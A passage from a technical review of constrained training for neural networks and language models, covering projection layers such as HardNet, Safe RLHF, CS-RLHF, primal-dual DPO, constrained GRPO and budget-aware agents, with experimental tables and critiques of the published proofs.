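| Source of problems | Change in loss | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (few examples) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP (many examples) | +41.1% | −0.7% |

The loss on MBPP rose sharply but accuracy barely changed, because most of the increase came from examples that the network still classified correctly, though with less confidence. That is a good trade if only the yes-or-no prediction matters, but a worse one if the predicted probabilities are used. A loss of 1.5 is also a lenient standard, since it corresponds to a probability of only 22% for the right answer. The experiment compared the method only with average-loss training. Giving HumanEval examples a larger weight in an ordinary loss might have produced a similar gain, but only if someone knew in advance which group needed it.

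### Letting the class of models grow

For neural networks, these guarantees on the loss include an error that more data cannot remove, because it comes from the network's limited flexibility. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (August 2026) removes this error for average constraints by using kernel models, which predict from weighted similarities to reference points, and raising the limit on their complexity as the sample grows. The limit rises fast enough that the models can eventually approximate any function in a very large class, but slowly enough that the sampling error still vanishes. With enough data, training can then get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss that satisfies the constraints, even when the losses are not convex.

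Whether it also returns a feasible model depends on what the paper calls the **closure-realization gap**, the distance between the constraint values that correspond to the best multipliers and those that optimal models attain. In the cosine problem, for example, the best multiplier corresponds to a constraint value of 0.5, which is only the average of the values at two minimisers, 0 and 1. The dual function has a kink at that multiplier. If it were differentiable there, the gap would be zero.

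When the gap is zero, both the loss and the constraints are learnable to any accuracy. Otherwise, a constraint error as large as the gap can remain, however much data there is. The gap is a property of the problem, so a better algorithm cannot reduce it.

The required sample size depends on the data distribution. The paper proves that no single sample size works for all distributions with a model class this flexible, even without constraints. It argues that earlier PACC guarantees have the same dependence, because they assume that some model satisfies the constraints by a margin, and that margin depends on the data. The result covers kernel models, not neural networks, and its feasibility part needs a further assumption about how the trained models behave as the sample grows.

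### Violations between the checked points

Some requirements apply to a continuous range of inputs, including those with no data. For example, a curve may be required never to fall, so its slope must be at least zero at every x. Training can check the slope only at chosen points. If those points are the multiples of h, a slope of 0.5 + cos(2πx/h) equals 1.5 at each of them and −0.5 halfway between them. The penalty is zero, but the curve falls once in every interval.

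*Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* measured how often this kind of failure happens. Each network fitted 100 noisy observations under the requirement that its output never decrease. Training checked the slope at 200 points, and the final test checked it at 10,000. The penalty method was close to a sequential one, with a linear violation penalty whose weight followed the largest remaining violation. The table shows averages over 100 runs of each method.

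| Method | Runs with no violation | Test points violated | Largest violation | Error on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 24% | 1.2 | 0.078 |
| Linear violation penalty | 2 | 0.6% | 0.0003 | 0.092 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2.0% | 0.0017 | 0.091 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 73 | 0.5% | 0.0002 | 0.093 |
| Neural slack variable | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Monotone network | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.085 |

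For most purposes, the count of runs without violations understates how well the penalty worked, because the violations it left were thousands of times smaller than those of the unconstrained network. But any violation is serious in some applications, such as option pricing, where a model must not allow a risk-free profit at any point.

Much of the failure in this test came from drift. Once the slope is positive, the penalty has no gradient, so later steps on the task loss can push the slope back below zero. In a separate test without a task loss, a network trained with the penalty met its constraints within about 2,000 steps and then stopped changing.

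Overfitting to the checked points was clearer in a network built from sine functions, which can change quickly over short distances. The penalty term became very small during training, but violations remained on the finer grid in all ten runs. Over those runs, 1.6% of the test points violated the requirement, and the largest violation averaged 0.38.

A neural slack variable is a second network, trained alongside the main one, whose output is always positive. An extra loss term pulls the main network's slope towards this output. The second network cannot match the slope perfectly, so some pull remains after the violations disappear, which prevents drift. The second network also favours smooth outputs, which makes the slope less likely to dip between training points. All ten runs with the sine-based network had no measured violations, and the error was 0.071, compared with 0.068 for the penalty.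 In the main test, the slack variable increased the training time from 32 to 45 seconds.

The slack-variable method still needs more points to check a constraint over more dimensions. In another experiment, the network had to be convex in two to five inputs, and every training step checked 10,000 new points. A grid of that many points would have 100 along each axis in two dimensions, but only about six along each axis in five. With two inputs, all five slack-variable runs passed a test on 10 million points. Three of five passed with three inputs, and none passed with four or five. The penalty failed in every run. A network that is convex by construction passed every time but fitted the data less well. With two inputs, its error was 0.054, compared with 0.042 for the slack-variable method.

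### Building the rule into the output

A network can also correct each answer before returning it. This works for new inputs because the correction happens when the input arrives and doesn't depend on how similar the input is to the training data.

For a single linear limit, a·y ≤ b, the correction has a simple formula. If the network's raw output is y, the layer returns

y − a·max(0, a·y − b)/‖a‖².

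A projection layer leaves permitted outputs unchanged and moves others to the nearest permitted point. In *HardNet*, Min and Azizan (2025) give the example of a network with two outputs, where the first must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, a raw output of (3, 5) breaks the rule, and the layer changes it to (4, 4).

They extend this to several limits at once, written l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where the matrix A and both bounds may depend on the input. The layer returns

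y + A⁺·[max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Each quantity that breaks its limit moves exactly to the boundary, while the other limited quantities keep their values. The result is not always the nearest permitted point, but the formula is quick to compute and differentiable, so the network can train with the layer in place. The formula requires that every input have at least one permitted output and that the rows of A be linearly independent, so A cannot have more rows than the network has outputs.

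Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class, networks with a layer of this kind can still approximate every function in that class that obeys the rule, provided that A varies continuously over a bounded, closed range of inputs. This holds because the layer can increase the distance to a function that obeys the rule by at most a constant factor.

The table compares HardNet with a fixed-weight quadratic penalty on violations across three tasks. Each figure is an average of five runs, and lower is better in every column.

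| Task | Penalty: task score | Penalty: largest violation | HardNet: task score | HardNet: largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a curve that must avoid certain regions | 2.36 | 3.70 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Solve optimisation problems with 100 variables | −13.13 | 0.4 | −14.10 | 0 |
| Steer a vehicle around two obstacles | 480 | 6.92 | 519 | 0 |

The first task tests new inputs most directly. Its 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, and the test covered −2 to 2. Outside the training range, the built-in rule kept the curve out of the forbidden regions, which also brought it closer to the true function. The network trained with a penalty did worse there than one with no constraint, whose error was 1.85. In the steering task, keeping the routes safe raised the value of the cost function. HardNet's value was 8% higher than the penalty's, and a conventional safe controller's was 948.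 On the optimisation problems, HardNet took 1,344 seconds to train, compared with 78 for the penalty.

### Curved rules and wrong rules

Many physical rules are not linear in the outputs, and the correction then has no simple formula. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (Iftakher, Golder and colleagues, 2025) introduces KKT-HardNet, which solves the KKT conditions for the nearest permitted output with repeated Newton steps, each using a linear approximation of the equations. If the solver converges, the rule holds to within the solver's tolerance.

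They compared it with a fixed-weight penalty on violations, using weights from 1 to 100 depending on the problem. The table lists the mean squared error, then the average violation, both on validation data.

| Problem | No constraint | Penalty | KKT-HardNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cubic equation | 124; 9.1 | 607; 0.12 | 76; 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Distillation, four equations | 0.00019; 0.007 | 0.00065; 0.011 | 0.00015; 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
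| Distillation, six equations | 4 × 10⁻⁸; 0.24 | 0.087; 0.025 | 0.111; 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Blending fuels to a sulphur limit | 68; 551 | 71; 29 | 92; 0.00001 |

KKT-HardNet nearly eliminated the violations in all four problems but improved the fit in only two. The two distillation rows suggest one reason. The simulated data satisfied the first four equations almost perfectly, and enforcing them reduced the error. With all six equations, the unconstrained network matched the data almost exactly but still had an average violation of 0.24, so the data probably did not obey the equations as written. A built-in constraint guarantees that the output satisfies the equations even if they are wrong, so enforcing all six moved the output away from the data.

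In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) start from the raw output and take gradient steps on the total squared violation until it is close to zero, which is simpler than searching for the nearest permitted output. They prove that the violation shrinks exponentially fast if a permitted output exists and the violation is smooth and meets the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which its gradient can vanish only where the violation is as small as possible. This excludes traps like the one in the cosine problem. The condition may be impossible to check for complicated nonconvex rules, but the program can still measure the remaining violation before it returns an answer.

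### Requirements that a layer cannot check

All of these layers need a rule that can be evaluated from the input and the output alone. They cannot enforce the requirement in the coding experiment, because the loss on a new example depends on whether the workflow solves the problem, which is what the network has to predict. They cannot enforce limits on average error rates either, since those limits concern many inputs at once and usually depend on the correct answers.

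Even if a layer can check a rule on new inputs, enforcing it may not achieve the rule's purpose. The MNIST limit applies to the error between the redrawn image and the original, so a layer could enforce it on every new image by moving the pixels towards the original. If the error were 0.04, moving each pixel halfway would reduce it to exactly 0.01. But the layer would need the original image to do this, while the network was supposed to redraw the image from only 20 numbers. Every image would meet the limit, even if the 20 numbers described it badly.

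"Do not give harmful advice" has no such formula. Whether advice is harmful depends on what it means, who receives it and what they do with it. A developer could train a second network to score answers for harm and build in a limit on that score. The layer would then guarantee a low score, but harmful advice that the second network failed to recognise would still get through.

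## What can constrained training guarantee for a language model?

Developers can use a second model to score a language model's answers for harm, then constrain the average score with the methods from the earlier sections. The guarantees are weaker here because a language model samples its answers at random and the harm score is only an estimate.

### Training on a learned reward

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on instructions paired with good answers. The result is the reference model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, r. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that people prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability

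1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

If the scores differ by 1, for example, people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time.

The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The KL term makes training less likely to exploit mistakes in the reward model, and the weight β is normally fixed.

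Holding a divergence at a target by adjusting its weight dates back to at least 2017, when Schulman and colleagues described a version of it while introducing proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm often used for the last stage of RLHF. Their method doubles the weight when an update moves the model much further than the target, and halves it when the update moves the model much less.

Dai and colleagues applied the same principle to harm in Safe RLHF, published in 2024. They trained a harm model alongside the reward model and stated the problem as

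maximise the average of r − β·KL, subject to the average of g being at most b,

where g is the harm score and b the threshold. They solved it with a Lagrangian method, using PPO to train the language model on r − λ·g, where λ is the learned multiplier.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, begin with a limit on every possible answer but then limit only the average, because they consider the original problem too hard for neural networks. A more basic obstacle is that a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small. Such a model cannot satisfy a strict limit on all its answers if any possible text exceeds that limit. Even the "almost everywhere" constraints of *Everywhere Learning* would then be infeasible if they applied to each random answer.

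### A fixed weight on the violation

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that Lagrangian methods guarantee feasibility only on average over a training run, while a developer releases one model. Their method, CS-RLHF, replaces the learned multiplier with a linear violation penalty of fixed weight τ:

maximise R − τ·max(0, G − b),

where R is the model's average reward and G its average harm score. Suppose every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. Their theorem states that if τ is at least R_max/ε, the best model for this problem earns at least as much reward as the best feasible model and exceeds the threshold by at most ε.

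The proof compares two models. Let R̂ and v̂ be the reward and violation of the best model for the penalised problem, and R* the reward of the best feasible model, which has no violation. The first model does at least as well on the penalised objective, so

R̂ − τ·v̂ ≥ R*.

Since τ·v̂ is never negative, R̂ is at least R*, which proves the first claim. Rearranging gives a bound on the violation:

v̂ ≤ (R̂ − R*)/τ.

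Two rewards between −R_max and R_max can differ by 2R_max, so guaranteeing a violation of at most ε requires τ ≥ 2R_max/ε, twice the weight in the theorem. The published proof gets the smaller weight by assuming R* ≥ 0, but the theorem does not include that assumption.

The difference matters, for example, when R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, which makes the theorem's weight 10. Model A has a reward of −1 and exactly meets the limit, while model B has a reward of 1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15. With τ = 10, A scores −1 and B scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so B scores higher even though its violation is larger than ε. With τ = 20, B scores 1 − 3 = −2, so A scores higher.

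Doubling the weight or shifting the rewards to lie between 0 and R_max fixes the error. The corrected theorem doesn't require convexity and holds for any set of models that contains a feasible one. But it describes only the best model in that set, and nobody can confirm that training has found that model. Even the best model can get more reward than the best feasible one only by breaking the limit.

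The experiments used a weight of 20, which Pandit and colleagues chose by trial without using R_max. Their settings clip scores at 50. If R_max is 50, the corrected bound allows an average violation of 2 × 50/20 = 5, which any model would meet because the harm score runs from 0 to 1. The theorem also leaves out the KL term they add in training.

The paper also lists thresholds of −0.4 and −0.5, but a harm score between 0 and 1 can't have a negative average. With these thresholds, the constraint can't be met, the penalty never switches off, and the method is a fixed-weight loss term with c = 20. The minus signs may be a mistake, because elsewhere the paper treats scores below 0.5 as safe.

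### The penalty or the harm model?

CS-RLHF changed the harm model as well as the training objective. Safe RLHF's harm model learns partly from comparisons between answers, while CS-RLHF's learns only from answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a language model with each combination of harm model and objective, then tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of 200 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. People judged the answers in the third and fourth columns, and WildGuard, an outside safety classifier, judged those in the last column.

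| Harm model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed violation penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Learned multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed violation penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The penalty improved safety with both harm models, by 10.5 and 20.5 percentage points. Changing the harm model improved it slightly more, by 14 and 24 points. So measuring harm better mattered at least as much as the choice of constrained method.

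The comparison gives weaker evidence about the methods themselves. The two harm models score on different scales, so a multiplier step size that suits one may be too small for the other. The code also applies the penalty to each small batch, which introduces the batch bias described earlier, so the penalty may have enforced a stricter requirement than the stated average.

In direct comparisons on 1,172 prompts, people modestly preferred CS-RLHF's answers to Safe RLHF's. Counting each tie as half a win, CS-RLHF's win rate was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. Against P-SACPO, a method that trains on helpfulness and harmlessness in separate steps, its harmlessness win rate was 51%, with 948 ties.

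A fixed weight of 30 brought every tested answer below the harm limit but made many answers much less helpful. This is a further sign that the penalty may have acted as a fixed-weight term, since raising the weight of an exact penalty doesn't reduce helpfulness further when the limit can be met.

### Guarantees for learned multipliers

Safe RLHF takes a lot of memory because it needs a reward model, a harm model and the language model. Du and colleagues reduce the number of trained models to two by building on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

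DPO relies on a formula for the ideal model. With reward r and KL weight β, the ideal probability of an answer is proportional to

(its probability under the reference model) × e^(r/β).

The reward can therefore be read from how much more likely the trained model makes an answer than the reference model does. The constrained version replaces r with r − λ·g. Nobody has comparisons based on that combination, only separate ones for helpfulness and harm, so Du and colleagues first train a model π_r on helpfulness alone. If π is the ideal constrained model, the formula gives

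g(y) = (β/λ)·log(π_r(y)/π(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

An answer's implied harm score therefore rises as π makes the answer less likely relative to the helpful-only model. Training adjusts π until these scores fit people's judgements about which of two answers is more harmful. The algorithm then samples answers from π, collects people's judgements of whether each is safe, estimates the average harm and updates λ. It repeats this K times.

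Du and colleagues prove that the reward shortfall and the average violation shrink towards zero given enough rounds, enough safety judgements and comparisons that cover the possible answers well. They assume that some model meets the limit with a margin and that a bound related to the multiplier is known. One part of the error shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds, each of which trains a language model.

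The guarantee applies to a random choice among the K models, the limitation Pandit and colleagues criticised. The bound treats every prompt–answer pair as a separate unknown and grows with the square root of their number. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to give a useful number for a real model.

Du and colleagues mostly kept λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4 in their experiments. They also took the model trained with λ = 2 and adapted the multiplier for less than an hour, using an existing harm model in place of human judges. This improved the results considerably. The fixed-λ models did worse than Beaver-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF, on the Safe RLHF test prompts. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods, the fixed-λ models beat all the other methods tested. These scores came from automatic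 reward and harm models.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address the final model directly. Their "optimistic" method uses the latest change in a gradient to predict the next gradient. In their code, the multiplier update replaces e, the current distance from the threshold, with 2e − e′, where e′ is the previous distance. This is the PI controller described earlier with κ = η, except that it acts on log λ.

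They illustrate the problem with a model that has only two possible answers. The first earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the first answer's probability must not exceed 0.3. The reference model already gives it a probability of 0.3, which is the correct solution. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method keeps oscillating around this solution, while the optimistic method converges to it.

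If training could adjust every answer's probability freely and exactly, each round would reduce the distance to the solution to at most ρ times its previous value, where ρ is a constant below 1. For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove only that the model comes close to the solution. Their proof allows a remaining error of up to 2/(1 − ρ) times an error term for a single update, which is 200 times that term if ρ is 0.99. The result also requires further assumptions about the network, including limits on how inaccurate the updates are.

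The optimistic method also did better on a language model with 7 billion parameters, where it met the safety limit and the standard method did not. But Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes that made the standard method unstable, and smaller steps might have removed much of the difference.

Learned multipliers can give a guarantee for the final model, at least in an idealised setting. The theorem for the fixed penalty is simpler, but it assumes that the training problem has already been solved.

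### When normalisation changes the weights

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a popular alternative to PPO that needs no separate model to predict rewards. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

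The obvious constrained version computes r − λ·g for each answer and normalises the sum. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this alters the effect of the multipliers. If each quantity is measured in units of its own standard deviation, its effective weight is

(its multiplier) × (its standard deviation) / (the standard deviation of the sum).

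Suppose four of eight answers solve a task, two break a rule, and one does both. The standard deviations are 0.5 for the task and 0.433 for the rule. The table shows the effective weights when the task has weight 1 and the multiplier on the rule rises from 1 to 3.

| Method | λ = 1: task | λ = 1: rule | λ = 3: task | λ = 3: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, then normalise | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
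| Normalise, then sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first row, tripling the multiplier raises the rule's weight by only 43% and more than halves the task's weight. The ratio between them still triples, so within this group the distortion affects only the overall scale. Combining groups causes a problem because each prompt has its own scale. If all eight answers fail the task, only the rule makes the sum vary, so the rule's effective weight is 1 even if its multiplier is 0.01.

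Girgis and colleagues therefore normalise each quantity separately and then combine the results using the multipliers. This removes the shared divisor but gives more weight to each violation of a rarely broken rule, because violations have a smaller standard deviation when one answer in eight breaks the rule than when half of them do. They acknowledge that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly. If every answer in a group breaks the rule, neither version pushes the model to obey it, because no answer is better than the average on that rule.

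They first tested the two versions on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged, with a 1% limit on each kind of violation. Normalising the sum pushed both violation rates almost to zero early on, even with small multipliers, and made training less stable. Normalising separately let the rates rise towards the limit, which left the agent more freedom to reach its goal. In a test with fixed weights, normalising the sum nearly eliminated lava visits even with a lava weight of 0.01, much as the formula predicts for groups in which no run reaches the goal.

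The second test used a driving benchmark and a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. Training aimed for 99% compliance with each of three rules. The table shows compliance on difficult real scenes, then the overall driving score on those scenes and on a set of synthetic scenes.

| Method | No at-fault collision | Stays on drivable area | Correct direction | Score, real | Score, synthetic |
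|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| PPO, learned multipliers | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.737 | 0.536 |
| GRPO, sum then normalise | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, normalise then sum | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Separate normalisation did better than the summed version on every reported measure, but none of its three compliance rates reached 99%. On the synthetic scenes, they ranged from 83% to 90%. PPO with learned multipliers had fewer collisions and a better score on the synthetic scenes. These results come from test scenes, so a requirement met in training could still have failed there.

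Girgis and colleagues trained a language model on school mathematics problems, rewarding short answers and treating correctness and two format rules as constraints. The baseline, GDPO, also normalises each reward separately but does not use learned multipliers.

| Method | Correct, 1.5B parameters | Correct, 3B | Correct, 7B | Average length, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned multipliers | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% | 328 tokens |
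| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% | 127 tokens |
| GRPO, sum then normalise | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% | 120 tokens |
| GRPO, normalise then sum | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% | 257 tokens |

At the largest size, the summed version produced answers half as long, but its correctness fell by more than 15 points. That is a poor result when correctness is the constraint and brevity is only the objective.

### Agents with a spending limit

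Limits on resource use are a cleaner test of constrained training than limits on harm, because a program can check resource use exactly. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to complete tasks within a stated budget of tokens, tool calls or steps (*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*). The agent sees its remaining budget at every turn.

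The constrained form of the problem sets a separate limit on the probability of overspending for each budget size. A single limit across all budgets would let an agent exceed tight budgets often, as long as it rarely exceeded generous ones. Lamb and colleagues compared ten ways of including the budget in training. For five of them, the table shows how far the share of tasks completed within budget fell below the best method's, averaged over eight experiments.

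| Treatment of overspending | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Linear violation penalty | 14.0 points |
| Learned price for each violation | 7.5 |
| Reward of −1 | 6.0 |
| Reward of 0 | 3.3 |
| Learned price plus linear penalty | 2.9 |

The linear violation penalty did worst, probably because its weight was too low. An agent that solved a task while exceeding its budget by 20% still received 0.9 out of 1, and the penalty never exceeded 0.5. An agent therefore always received more for succeeding over budget than for failing within it. Lamb and colleagues had taken the weight from earlier work instead of tuning it.

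Most of these comparisons used one training run, so the gap between 2.9 and 3.3 is weak evidence of a real difference. A reward of −1 generally gave the best compliance, but no method ensured compliance every time. The learned multipliers had a cap, and Lamb and colleagues warn that the capped updates do not guarantee the target rate of violations. They advise anyone with a strict budget to stop the agent when the budget runs out.

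Some large developers use related penalties. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash use a penalty that rises linearly from the first action, and the developers of Kimi K3 use a step penalty for exceeding a budget. The first resembles a fixed-weight loss term and the second a violation penalty. Both control a model's resource use, not how harmful its answers are.

### A low average score and harmful answers

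Suppose training succeeds and keeps the average harm score at or below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. At most 10% of answers can then score above 0.5, because a larger share would push the average over the limit. A service that gives a million answers a day could still give nearly 100,000 such answers. Safe RLHF's scale is more permissive because safe answers have negative scores, so with a limit of zero, ten answers scoring −1 can offset one scoring +10.

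A developer can instead limit the share of answers that score above a chosen value, as Girgis and colleagues do with their driving rules. People can understand this limit because it is a rate, but a rate of one in a thousand still permits individual failures. The limit also holds only for prompts like those in training, and people who want harmful answers may write very different ones.

The harm model makes mistakes too. Pandit and colleagues had people check 898 CS-RLHF answers that the new harm model had classified as safe, and they found 56 (about 6%) unsafe. Constrained training doesn't discourage such answers, and it makes them more likely when the reward model gives them a high score.

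Flagging safe answers as unsafe reduces helpfulness. On 1,000 labelled examples, Safe RLHF's harm model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. The new model, trained on the same data for this test, flagged 22 safe answers and missed 8 unsafe ones. Pandit and colleagues attribute the false flags to the comparisons, which force the model to score one safe answer as worse than another. They calculate that with about five answers, this can raise a safe answer's score above zero, which marks it as unsafe. But their calculation holds the safer answer's score fixed. If that score can fall too, both can stay below zero in the right order, so comparisons create a risk of this error without making it inevitable.

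Developers can allow for errors in a learned score by training against the worst score within a chosen distance of it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, develop this idea for general objectives and prove convergence to points that pass a first-order test. This method protects against errors of the size and kind that the developer allowed for. If the learned score misses a type of harm entirely, an accurate score may be far outside the chosen distance.

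A developer who needs every answer to meet a limit can enforce it on each answer's score when the model is in use. Pandit and colleagues generate ten answers to each prompt and choose the one with the highest reward after a penalty for that answer's violation of the limit. Discarding every answer that scores over the limit would enforce it exactly, if the system may refuse when none remains. In a test on 80 prompts, the penalty-based selection let through four harmful CS-RLHF answers. People judged the other 76 safe, compared with 49 for Safe RLHF.
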